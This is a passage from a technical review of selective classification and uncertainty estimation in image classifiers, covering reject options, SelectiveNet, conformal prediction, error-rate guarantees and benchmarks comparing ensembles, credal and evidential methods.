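The engineer chooses the reward $o$, which is greater than 1. With $o = 2$, a network that assigns all its probability to "don't know" has a loss of 0.69, whatever the correct class is. Its loss would be much larger if it assigned nearly all its probability to a wrong class.

At this setting, if an X-ray has a 0.9 chance of showing pneumonia, an ideal network would minimize its average loss by putting 0.8 on pneumonia and 0.2 on "don't know". If the chance is 0.6, it would put 0.2 on pneumonia and 0.8 on "don't know". The "don't know" output therefore depends only on the probability of the most likely class, which softmax confidence already estimates. Adding the class can still help if the changed loss happens to produce a better network, but it provides no new kind of information about the input.

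Some versions train the extra output on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Hasan and colleagues note that a suitable set of examples may be hard to define or unavailable. In the keyboard and porcupine experiment described earlier, such an output mostly caught inputs similar to its training examples.

SelectiveNet trains the classifier and the selection function together. Geifman and El-Yaniv explain the idea with an example of two students who must each answer five of ten exam questions. One who studies only the five easiest topics will probably do better than one who spreads the same effort over all ten. Similarly, a network that will decline the hardest 10% of images could devote its capacity to the rest.

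The network has a shared body and three output parts. One gives the prediction $f(x)$, another gives a selection score $g(x)$ between 0 and 1, and an auxiliary part $h(x)$ makes ordinary predictions during training only. The network answers when $g(x)$ is above 0.5, or above a threshold set on fresh data. (Hasan and colleagues print this rule the wrong way round.) The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left[\hat r(f,g) + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \hat\phi)^2\right] + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

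Here $c$ is the target coverage, and $\hat r$ is the selective risk with cross-entropy as the loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and $\lambda$ to 32.

Suppose four training images have losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0, and the target coverage is 75%. The main part of the training loss is the average loss on the images the network answers, plus a penalty if coverage falls below the target. If the network answers all four, this value is 0.65. If it declines the hardest image, the value falls to 0.2. If it declines the two hardest, the average loss falls to 0.15, but coverage is only 50% and the penalty adds 2. Declining one image therefore gives the lowest value. The auxiliary part of the training loss includes all four images, because otherwise the network might start declining the hard ones before it had learned the basic features that would help classify them.

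On CIFAR-10, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 2.43% at 90% coverage, compared with 2.89% for a softmax threshold on an ordinary network with the same body. That is about 41 fewer errors on the 10,000 test images, but SelectiveNet requires a separate network for each target coverage.

### Whether special training helps

Hasan and colleagues argue that experts refuse to approve deep networks because the networks lack knowledge awareness, and they tested three losses that use an added "don't know" class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 50 passes through the data with ordinary cross-entropy, then for 10 more with one of these losses. They ranked the test images by the "don't know" output and by several simple scores from the same network, and measured accuracy on the best-ranked 90%.

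With the Deep Abstaining Classifier's loss, accuracy was 93.3% using the added class and 94.3% using the simple Gini score, which made about 85 fewer errors among 9,000 answers. The other two losses gave nearly the same result, and the Gini score also gave higher accuracy with a different network and on photographs of house numbers.

Hasan and colleagues nevertheless credit the special losses because every network in their comparison was trained with one. But without a network trained with cross-entropy alone, their experiment cannot show that these losses help. Ten more passes with cross-entropy would have supplied that comparison. The experiment does show that a builder who already has a network trained with a special loss should probably ignore its "don't know" output and use a simple score instead.

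*Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) introduced a method that adds a class for declining to answer and gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels. It compared this method on CIFAR-10 with results published for earlier methods, and the comparison included ordinary networks.

| Method | Error at full coverage | Error at 90% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax threshold | 6.79% | 2.89% |
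| SelectiveNet | 6.79% | 2.43% |
| Deep Gamblers | 6.12% | 2.19% |
| Self-adaptive training | 6.05% | 1.93% |

Both added-class methods beat the softmax threshold, but both were already more accurate before declining any inputs. Deep Gamblers led by 0.67 percentage points at full coverage and by 0.70 at 90% coverage. Much of its advantage may therefore come from a better classifier rather than better decisions about when to decline.

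For classifiers specially designed to decline some cases, *Towards Better Selective Classification* generally recommends keeping the specially trained network but using its ordinary class scores to select which cases to answer. This improved results at every coverage level and on every dataset tested.

The widest comparison found no advantage for special training. Pugnana and colleagues tested 18 methods on 44 datasets of images and tables, and divided each method's error rate by that of always guessing the most common class. At 70% coverage on datasets with more than two classes, the lowest scores were 0.117 for an ensemble that averaged softmax confidence and 0.127 for a single network with a softmax threshold. The same two methods also did best on two-class datasets, with 0.365 and 0.363, while Deep Gamblers scored 0.564. Their lead is not decisive, because between 8 and 14 methods were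 statistically indistinguishable from the best at any given coverage. Still, someone who must choose a method without further testing has little reason to start with a special loss.

Recent work with a larger network supports the same conclusion. In the ImageNet benchmark of *probly*, an ordinary ResNet-50 was highly competitive at choosing which images to decline. Several ensemble methods beat it, including some that express uncertainty as distributions and some that use credal sets, while evidential networks consistently did worse than the ResNet-50.

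### What limits the ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, ask why real classifiers fall short of a perfect ranking. If a classifier has an accuracy of $A$ on all inputs, the best possible accuracy at coverage $c$ is

$$\overline{\mathrm{acc}}(c) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \le A \\ A/c & \text{if } c > A \end{cases}$$

The earlier classifier with 95% accuracy could in principle make no errors at 90% coverage. Its actual accuracy at that coverage was 97.8%, so the gap is 2.2 percentage points.

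Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of several terms. These come from inputs whose class nobody could predict with certainty, a model too weak to learn the right decision, cases ranked in the wrong order, random error from small test sets, and flawed training or a change in the data. Their experiments confirmed that noisy labels and small networks both widen the gap.

They also tested whether better calibration narrows the gap. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling clearly reduced the calibration error of three networks but hardly changed the gap, while an ensemble of five networks narrowed it most. Temperature scaling can slightly change how inputs rank by confidence. For example, an X-ray with logits (2.8, 0, 0) has a confidence of 0.89 and one with (2, 0, −10) has 0.88, but at a temperature of 2 their confidences become 0.67 and 0.73. Such swaps are too few or too random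 to help much. Some other calibration methods do harm, such as histogram binning, which replaces all scores in a range with one value, so the classifier can no longer rank those cases to choose which to decline first.

To check whether a classifier's confidence ranking could be improved, an engineer can train a second model to predict the classifier's errors from its internal features. If the second model predicts errors better than the confidence score does, the features contain useful information that the score leaves out. Sometimes a different formula for the score is enough to improve the ranking. *How to fix a broken confidence estimator* (2023) compares scores that engineers can compute from a trained network's outputs without retraining.

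### Which cases the classifier declines

A classifier can have a low selective risk because it mostly answers the easy, common cases. Pugnana and colleagues examined 18 methods on seven two-class datasets in which the rarer class made up at most a quarter of the cases. At 70% coverage, 11 of the methods reduced the rarer class's share of the answered cases to less than half its original share. For SelectiveNet, the share fell to 37.5% of its original value. With the same reduction, patients with a disease that affected 10% of a clinic's patients would make up less than 4% of those the classifier handled by itself.

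This is tolerable, and may even be desirable, if a doctor sees the declined patients. However, it makes the error rate on the answered cases a poor measure of how well the classifier recognises the disease. Two of the 18 methods, designed to preserve the ranking between the two classes, kept the share almost constant.

Declining can also raise the error rate for some groups. Suppose a network misclassifies 100 of 1,000 patients from a small group and is confident about all 100, perhaps because it relies on a misleading feature. If it declines to classify 500 others in the group whom it would have classified correctly, the group's error rate among the remaining patients rises from 10% to 20%, even if the overall rate falls. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) describes this problem. An engineer who reports only the overall selective risk will not notice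 it.

### A second threshold for unfamiliar inputs

Most of these experiments used test images from the same source as the training data, so they measured how well a classifier avoids ordinary mistakes. Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish ambiguity rejection, where the input lies close to the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, where it lies far from the training data. They cite a medical system that declines to make predictions for patients younger than those in its training data, regardless of the predicted probabilities.

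Unfamiliar inputs can raise a selective risk that looked safe. If the classifier that made 200 errors in 9,000 answers also classifies 100 X-rays of a disease it has no class for, all 100 of those answers will be wrong, and its error rate will rise from 2.2% to 3.3% (300 errors in 9,100 answers).

*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two scores with separate thresholds. The classifier answers only if the input looks familiar enough and confidence in the predicted class is high enough. On standard benchmarks, using both scores was notably more reliable than using one when the unfamiliar images differed strongly from the training data, but only marginally better when they resembled it.

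### Guaranteeing an error rate

In their 2017 paper, Geifman and El-Yaniv showed how to choose a threshold so that the selective risk stays below a chosen limit with high probability. The engineer needs a set of labelled cases that the network did not train on. Suppose that the classifier answers $m$ of them at some threshold and makes $k$ errors. The upper bound $b$ on the true error rate is the solution of

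$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{m}{j}\, b^j (1-b)^{m-j} = \delta$$

The left side is the chance of $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. Setting $\delta = 0.05$ gives at least 95% confidence that the true rate is below $b$.

If the classifier made no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-b)^m = \delta$. A classifier with a true error rate of 0.1% would get 3,000 cases in a row right with a probability of $0.999^{3000}$, or just under 5%. So 3,000 accepted test cases without an error support an error rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. A single error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases. Supporting a rate below one in a million would require about three million accepted cases without an error. If the classifier declines half its inputs, the engineer has to collect and label twice as many.

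These figures apply to one threshold, fixed before the engineer looks at the test cases. An engineer who tries many thresholds on the same cases and keeps the best will sometimes pick one that did well by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about $\log_2 m$ steps for $m$ labelled cases, and divide $\delta$ by the number of steps to account for the repeated tries. With 8,000 labelled cases there are 13 steps, so $\delta = 0.05$ becomes 0.05/13 for each step, and the classifier needs about 5,600 accepted cases without an error to support the same 0.1% limit on the error rate.

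Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method at 99.9% confidence. The table shows the share of test images that the networks could still answer.

| Dataset and network | Coverage with error below 2% | Coverage with error below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 84.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 21.3% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 25.9% | 48.8% |

The measured error rates stayed below the limits in all six cases. The networks date from 2017, and more accurate ones would answer more often. The guarantee works only by making the classifier decline until its remaining answers are accurate enough, so it doesn't make a weak classifier useful. On ImageNet, with an error limit of 2%, the classifier declined to classify three quarters of the images.

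### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes instead of a single answer, and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. It works with any trained classifier. In the common version, split conformal prediction, an engineer with 999 labelled calibration cases and an error level of 10% would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a score for how badly a class fits an input, such as 1 minus the softmax output for that class.
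2. Compute the score of the correct class for each of the 999 cases, none of which the network trained on.
3. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every class whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the 900th score is 0.8, the set contains every class with a softmax output of at least 0.2. An X-ray with outputs of 0.94 for pneumonia, 0.05 for healthy and 0.02 for tuberculosis gets a set containing only pneumonia. One with outputs of 0.40, 0.55 and 0.05, in the same order, gets a set containing both pneumonia and healthy.

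The guarantee holds if the new case comes from the same source as the 999 others. The score of its correct class is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set includes the correct class. The guarantee doesn't require calibrated probabilities or even a good classifier, but a poor classifier gets a high threshold and returns large sets.

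A hospital could use the sets as a reject option by accepting an answer when the set contains one class and referring the patient otherwise. Hasan and colleagues describe a version in which the classifier declines only when the set is empty, and otherwise gives the class that fits best. The classifier then answers more cases but ignores the uncertainty indicated by a set with two classes.

The 90% applies to all the sets together, not to the single-class answers that the hospital accepts. Suppose 700 of 1,000 patients get a single class and 300 get two. If every two-class set contains the right diagnosis, all 100 misses fall among the 700, an error rate of 14%. A hospital that wants a limit on errors among accepted answers needs the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv or something similar.

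The guarantee also holds only on average over cases, not for each patient or group. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 100 have a rare one. If the sets contain the right diagnosis for 855 of the common cases and 45 of the rare ones, the set coverage is 90%, yet the sets miss the rare condition in 55 of its 100 cases. The engineer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled cases from every group, and a rare condition has few. The bound on selective risk also applies only to the average over cases.

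### When the guarantees stop holding

Both guarantees assume that future data resemble the calibration data. If a hospital calibrates on patients from its own wards, the guarantee applies to that mix of patients, including unusual cases at their normal rate. It does not extend to a new scanner, another hospital or a disease that starts to spread after calibration. And if the correct diagnosis is missing from the list of classes, no conformal set can contain it.

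Rabanser and Papernot measured how well a reject option works when the data change. They tested a cancer-detection network on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. They also tested networks trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs with increasing amounts of artificial damage. The gap to a perfect ranking widened as the change grew, because the networks made more errors and their confidence became less useful for identifying wrong answers. A threshold that met its limit on the old data could therefore fail on the new data, and the rate at which the classifier declines might not rise enough for anyone to notice.

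## Testing whether the uncertainty estimates can be relied on

An uncertainty estimate that is good for one purpose can be useless for another, so a tester has to decide what the estimate is for before choosing a measure. In recent benchmarks, few methods detect their own errors better than a plain network does, but ensembles and some credal methods are better at recognising clearly unfamiliar images. This advantage shrinks when the unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. Researchers also dispute whether any of these estimates measures epistemic uncertainty.

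### Which measure answers which question

Suppose a classifier labels four X-rays, and its answers, ordered from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Its accuracy is 1 if it answers only the first one or two, 0.67 if it answers three, and 0.75 if it answers all four. The average of these four values, 0.85, approximates the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. A perfect ranking would put the error last and raise the area to 0.94. The area under the risk-coverage curve uses error rates instead of accuracies, so lower is better.

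Both areas improve when the ranking gets better or the classifier makes fewer errors. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) depends only on the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one, so random uncertainty estimates would give about 0.5. In the example, the wrong answer has a higher uncertainty than two of the three right ones, so the AUROC is 0.67.

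AUROC and the area under the accuracy-rejection curve can favour different classifiers. A classifier that is right 60% of the time and always gives its errors higher uncertainty than its correct answers has an AUROC of 1 and an area of 0.91. One that is right 95% of the time but assigns uncertainty at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an area of 0.95. A hospital should choose the second unless its doctors can review more than about a third of the cases.

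Two ImageNet benchmarks appear to conflict over evidential networks because they used different measures. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared 19 methods in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found that evidential networks had a considerably higher AUROC for detecting errors than the rest. But these networks were less accurate, and they lost their advantage when the measure took accuracy into account. The benchmark in *probly* ranked them below a plain network using the accuracy-rejection area, which also depends on accuracy.

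Testers also use the AUROC for unfamiliar inputs, where it is the probability that an unfamiliar input has a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

| Question | Measure | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate are the answers if the classifier may decline? | Accuracy-rejection or risk-coverage area | Whether a gain comes from the ranking or the classifier |
| Are wrong answers more uncertain than right ones? | AUROC for errors | How many errors there are |
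| Are unfamiliar inputs more uncertain than familiar ones? | AUROC for unfamiliar inputs | How rare they are |
| Are the stated probabilities correct on average? | Expected calibration error | The ranking |
| Does the system reject both errors and unfamiliar inputs? | Joint measures, such as DS-F1 | Performance at any other mix of inputs |

In the paper that proposed separate thresholds for familiarity and confidence, Li and colleagues introduced two joint measures. The first, DS-F1, counts an answer as a success only if the input is familiar and the answer is right. With $T$ successes, $A$ answered inputs of any kind and $N$ familiar inputs in the test, the score for one pair of thresholds is

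$$F_1 = \frac{2T}{A+N}$$

Suppose a test contains 1,000 familiar and 100 unfamiliar X-rays. The classifier answers 900 of the familiar ones, 850 correctly, and 30 of the unfamiliar ones. Its score is 1,700/1,930, or 0.88. DS-F1 is the highest score that any pair of thresholds achieves. The second measure, DS-AURC, is the area under the curve of the lowest selective risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage.

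Both measures give optimistic results, because they use the thresholds that work best on the test images. Two scores also can't do worse than one by these measures, since setting one threshold to accept everything gives the single-score result. A fairer test fixes the thresholds in advance. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using CIFAR-10 photographs as the unfamiliar images, then tested them on handwritten digits. The two thresholds together scored 26.0 out of 100, compared with 24.4 for a confidence threshold alone, but this was well short of the 31.9 that the best pair for the digits would have scored.

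### Rare inputs and false alarms

Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95% of these while raising false alarms on 5% of familiar inputs. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are unfamiliar and 99,900 are familiar. The detector raises 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are true. For half of the alarms to be true, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%.

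AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it does not depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, the detector in the example has an AUROC of 0.99. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.82 would catch only about 36 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs at the same false alarm rate.

Whether 4,995 false alarms are too many depends on the consequences of each one. A clinic whose doctors can review 5% of all images might accept them, since the classifier would then answer only 5 unfamiliar inputs instead of 100. That many false alarms would be intolerable in a car that brakes at every alarm. A tester should therefore report the expected numbers of alarms and misses at a realistic rate of unfamiliar inputs. Many benchmarks use equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, so the proportion of alarms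 that are correct in such a test is a poor estimate of the proportion in service.

### The *probly* benchmark

The 2026 benchmark in *probly*, a software package for uncertainty estimation, is one of the broadest so far. It compares a plain ResNet-50 with 23 alternatives on ImageNet, each averaged over three runs. The table shows a selection. The first column of figures is the accuracy-rejection area, and the other two are AUROCs for unfamiliar images.

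| Method | Catching errors | Near misses | Clearly unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
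| DDU | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| SNGP | 0.892 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
| Evidential network | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network (evidential) | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |
| EffCre (credal) | 0.860 | 0.644 | 0.678 |

Only six of the 23 alternatives beat the plain network at catching errors. The deep ensemble did best, with a lead of 0.008, or about eight more correct answers per thousand, averaged over all levels of coverage. On clearly unfamiliar images, the ensemble led the plain network by 0.041, and several credal methods did slightly better. On unfamiliar images that resembled familiar ones, the ensemble led by only 0.006, while the best credal method led by 0.029.

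The evidential networks scored below the plain network in every column. The posterior network, which bases its evidence on how densely the training data surround an input, was the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. But EffCre, which returns sets of probabilities, scored lowest at catching errors, so this approach does not guarantee good results.

The column for near misses averages two very different collections. SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from classes chosen for their resemblance to ImageNet classes. NINCO contains 5,879 images that researchers inspected one by one, because earlier collections of "unfamiliar" images contained ImageNet objects. The deep ensemble had an AUROC of 0.717 on SSB-hard and 0.849 on NINCO. Its AUROC on NINCO was higher than on the two collections that the benchmark counts as clearly unfamiliar (0.825 for textures and 0.815 for plants and animals). For a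 new disease that resembles pneumonia, the SSB-hard result is more relevant than the average.

Results on small images do not transfer well to large ones. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, DDU scored 0.899 on near misses and the plain network 0.872, but on ImageNet DDU scored almost 0.1 lower than the plain network. *probly* nevertheless recommends DDU to users who can use only one network. That seems reasonable for catching errors, but not for near misses on large photographs. Mucsányi and colleagues also compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and found that the methods ranked substantially differently on nine of thirteen tasks.

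The results also depend on the formula for disagreement. Mutual information is the usual choice, but *probly* also tested a formula that measures how much less probability the members give to the ensemble's top class than to their own. This is zero whenever all members have the same top class, so outputs of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4) show no disagreement, although their mutual information is 0.09 bits. With this formula, the ensemble's AUROC on SSB-hard fell from 0.717 to 0.663, and SNGP's fell from 0.683 to 0.523, barely better than guessing. A low score may therefore be due to the formula rather than the models. For catching errors, which relies on total uncertainty, the choice of formula made little difference to most methods.

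### Comparison with other benchmarks

Jaeger and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion in 2023. According to Li and colleagues' summary, they found that methods that are better at detecting unfamiliar inputs are not necessarily better at catching errors. In the table, for example, the Laplace approximation beats the plain network on both kinds of unfamiliar image but is worse at catching errors. Li and colleagues also report that no method leads on every measure in OpenOOD, a widely used collection of tests for unfamiliar images.

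Their own 2026 experiments used the OpenOOD datasets and the joint measures. For an ImageNet transformer, they added a familiarity threshold based on the Mahalanobis distance to an ordinary confidence threshold. The risk-coverage area fell from 0.098 to 0.077 (21%) on clearly unfamiliar images, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 (6%) on near misses, where the best achievable F1 score barely changed, from 70.55 to 70.56 out of 100. These results are consistent with *probly*'s conclusion that near misses remain largely unsolved.

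How a network was trained can matter as much as the choice of uncertainty score. Li and colleagues compared ordinary training on CIFAR-100 with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. CutMix made the network better at recognising handwritten digits as unfamiliar but worse at ranking its own errors. The joint measures favoured ordinary training, so a developer who relied only on the digit test would have chosen the less reliable classifier.

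### When the data shift

Familiar classes can also appear in worse conditions, such as fog or blur. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig et al., 2019) was one of the early benchmarks to show that uncertainty estimates can become less reliable as the data shift.

Mucsányi and colleagues also found that as they damaged CIFAR-10 photographs more severely, the networks made more errors and their uncertainty estimates became less useful for finding those errors. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from about 78% on undamaged photographs to below 25% at the most severe level, yet the AUROC for detecting errors stayed almost constant for nearly every method. They suggest that the variety of the ImageNet training photographs may explain the difference.

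The error rate among accepted answers can rise even when the AUROC stays the same. Suppose a threshold accepts 90% of a classifier's correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones under all conditions. If 80% of all answers are correct, 7.7% of the accepted ones are wrong. If only 25% are correct, that figure rises to 50%, although the uncertainty estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones as well as before. Testers therefore need to report the selective risk (the error rate among accepted answers) at the chosen threshold under each kind of shift, as well as the AUROC.

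The same study gives a reason to be cautious about tuning. The Mahalanobis distance was best at telling moderately damaged photographs from undamaged ones, probably because it was the only method trained to detect exactly that damage. It lost this advantage when the damage was one level more severe.

### Tests on patients

The retinal experiments of Toure and Stephens, described earlier, also serve as a medical benchmark. With 20% of the images referred, the network classified 43.9% of the remaining treatable cases as safe when referrals were based on softmax confidence, 40.1% when based on total entropy, and 33.9% when based on mutual information.

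Disagreement between the sampled networks was therefore clearly more useful than confidence on the retinal images, whereas confidence was hard to beat in the ImageNet tests. ImageNet benchmarks, unlike this test, treat all errors alike. Severe disease is rare in the retinal images, and a score that finds common errors well can be poor at finding the rare, dangerous ones.

Toure and Stephens designed two scores for the dangerous grades. The more elaborate one performed better with an ensemble of five networks, as it had with Monte Carlo dropout. A comparison by researchers who did not design the scores would be more convincing.

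Researchers also tested a network trained to predict deaths among intensive-care patients on the records of newborns. Softmax confidence separated the newborns from the other patients with an AUROC of 0.688, and mutual information did so with an AUROC of 0.802. Even the second figure is unimpressive given how different newborns are from the other patients. The date of birth would have separated the groups perfectly, so a hospital should add such simple checks before relying on an uncertainty estimate.

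### Checking the estimates against people

Most datasets have only one label per image, which can't show whether the true probability of a class is 0.6 or 0.9. A few datasets have labels from many people for each image. If 9 of 15 specialists choose one class, 0.6 can serve as an estimate of that class's true probability.

Mucsányi and colleagues compared estimates of aleatoric uncertainty with disagreement among people who labelled ImageNet photographs. For almost all methods, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.46. Nobody knows the highest correlation possible with these labels, but the estimates follow human disagreement only loosely.

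*probly* used such labels to test whether credal sets contain the right probabilities. On microscope images of mouse bone, with about 15 expert labels per image, the sets from three methods contained the experts' distribution for only 2% to 4% of the images. On a small collection of magnetic resonance images, one method reached 83%, but its sets were much wider. The other two stayed below 30%.

The bone result probably makes the sets look worse than they are. If all 15 experts agree, the observed share is exactly 1, and an ensemble whose members predict 0.98 and 0.99 fails the test even though its answer is good enough to use. Still, a user who takes a range of 0.7 to 0.8 to mean that the true probability lies inside it would often be wrong.

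The labels also show how far conformal prediction falls short for individual images. On the bone images, with a target of 90%, the sets from the common version described earlier contained the right class for 90% of the images on average. But only 74% of the sets included classes that together had at least 90% of the experts' votes. Another version raised this to 79% by returning larger sets, averaging 1.8 classes instead of 1.5.

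### Whether the two kinds of uncertainty can be separated

Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty matters because they call for different responses. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a camera image. If the object is clearly visible but unfamiliar to the system, a person may be able to name it. If something hides the object, asking a person is pointless, and the system should take another picture.

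Mucsányi and colleagues tested twelve methods that estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by decomposing entropy. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. At 0.99, the two estimates rank the images almost identically, so a system could not use them to decide whether to request a second opinion or another picture. The correlation between a plain network's entropy and the Mahalanobis distance was only 0.15, so they recommended pairing separate estimators instead of decomposing a single one.

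De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation between the two estimates does not prove failure. If ambiguous images are also rare in the training data, their true aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties are both high, so good estimates of the two must be correlated. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this and estimated that the unavoidable correlation is at most 0.45. But they calculated that limit using the models' own epistemic estimates, whose quality is in dispute.

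In their reply, de Jong and colleagues use a better test, which changes one kind of uncertainty and checks whether the estimate of the other stays the same. They changed epistemic uncertainty by training networks on between 1% and 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the training labels. An estimate should respond only to its own kind of uncertainty. Checking that it responds to its own kind is not enough, because total uncertainty rises in both experiments and would pass as an estimate of either kind.

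No method passed the whole test. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew, although the images were no noisier. The entropy decomposition did better than the main alternative, which learns a variance for each logit. For a deep ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate passed both halves of the test, but the aleatoric estimate failed. This is encouraging for knowledge awareness, which depends on the epistemic estimate.

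Pretraining may explain part of the disagreement. Mucsányi and colleagues started from pretrained networks. Toure and Stephens found much worse separation with a frozen pretrained network, and they argue that the high correlations reflect the use of pretraining as much as the formula. De Jong and colleagues also found that fine-tuned networks behave differently from those trained from scratch. Unfortunately, most engineers with small medical datasets have to start from a pretrained network.

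The formula also limits the epistemic estimate. With two classes, the aleatoric and epistemic parts add up to at most 1 bit, so if the aleatoric estimate is 0.9 bits, the epistemic estimate can be at most 0.1 bits, however little the network knows. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) found that for ensembles of limited size, the aleatoric part must be larger than the epistemic part when confidence is high, whatever probabilities the members give.

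When an ensemble's average prediction is confident, having few networks limits how much epistemic uncertainty it can show. Suppose two networks give pneumonia an average probability of 0.95. They disagree most if one outputs 1 and the other 0.9, which gives 0.23 bits of aleatoric and 0.05 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With 20 networks, 19 could output 1 and one could output 0. The average is still 0.95, but all 0.29 bits of uncertainty are now epistemic. Christensen and colleagues find that larger ensembles reduce the problem. They also think this limit helps explain why epistemic estimates shrink as networks become larger and more confident.

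### What "reducible" means

Most textbooks define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data can remove, and most researchers measure it by mutual information. Young proved in 2026 that the definition and the measure can conflict. Suppose a disease looks different in children, and every training X-ray comes from an adult. More X-rays of adults will never show what the disease looks like in a child, but a few X-rays of children would. Mutual information, even when calculated exactly, includes this uncertainty, but the uncertainty does not fit the definition of epistemic because more data of the same kind cannot remove it.

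Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would remove, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove. In the coin-flip problem described earlier, ten labelled examples from the other region would cut the last part from 0.368 nats to below 0.007. If examples from that region make up a small share of the training data, the number of samples needed grows in inverse proportion to that share. For example, if one X-ray in 10,000 shows a child, a training set of 1,000 will usually contain no X-rays of children.

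One could reply that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily more of the same kind. Young answers that this abandons the usual definition, because reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect. Gillis and Trappenberg partly agree. They call the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either, depending on the model and the features. For example, differences between patients that look like noise may become predictable once the network also receives their age.

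Researchers often check an epistemic estimate by training on more data and seeing whether the estimate falls, as in the first experiment of de Jong and colleagues. This tests only the uncertainty that more of the same data would remove. It doesn't test the uncertainty that comes from cases unlike that data, such as a new disease or a new scanner, which matters more for safety.

The evidence is mixed on whether epistemic estimates show where more data would help. If they do, a network should learn faster when engineers label the examples with the highest estimates. *probly* tested this by repeatedly adding labelled examples and averaging the accuracy over the rounds. On one synthetic dataset, an ensemble averaged 0.783 with examples chosen by its epistemic estimate and 0.857 with examples chosen by total uncertainty. A plain network trained on randomly chosen examples reached 0.875. On a dataset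 of handwritten letters, choosing by the ensemble's epistemic estimate beat random choice, 0.960 to 0.934, but choosing by total uncertainty did equally well.

### Epistemic calibration

Hoarau proposed in 2026 that testers should check epistemic estimates in much the same way as they check confidence. The proposal covers problems with two classes. Take all inputs for which an ensemble gives the same collection of probabilities, for example those where half the members give pneumonia 0.6 and half give it 0.8. The mean is 0.7 and the variance, which serves as the epistemic estimate, is 0.01. The ensemble is epistemically calibrated if the average squared distance between the members' probabilities and the true frequency $r$ equals this variance:

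$$\mathbb{E}[(r-\phi)^2] = (r-\bar\phi)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\phi]$$

Here $\phi$ is a member's probability and $\bar\phi$ is the mean. The two sides of the requirement match only if $r = \bar\phi$. If 70% of these patients have pneumonia, the average squared distance is 0.01, which equals the reported variance. If 80% have it, the average squared distance is 0.02, twice the reported variance. The method must pass this check for every collection of probabilities it produces, which is stricter than ordinary calibration. An ensemble could be right on average across cases with a mean of 0.7, yet overestimate the rate where its members agree and underestimate it where they differ, or the reverse.

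Hoarau provides an error measure that converges to the true value as the test data grow, and reports substantial differences between methods with similar accuracy. A theorem in the same paper implies that in an epistemically calibrated model, the members' disagreement contains no information about the correct class beyond what the mean provides, so it would not help find errors once the mean is known. Disagreement that does help find errors, as in the retinal test, would be a sign of poor epistemic calibration.

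The criterion has a serious weakness as a test of knowledge awareness. A single calibrated network has zero variance and a correct mean, so it passes even though its epistemic estimate is zero for every input. Like ordinary calibration, the criterion also applies only to the mix of inputs in the test, so a model that passes on adults may still fail on children.

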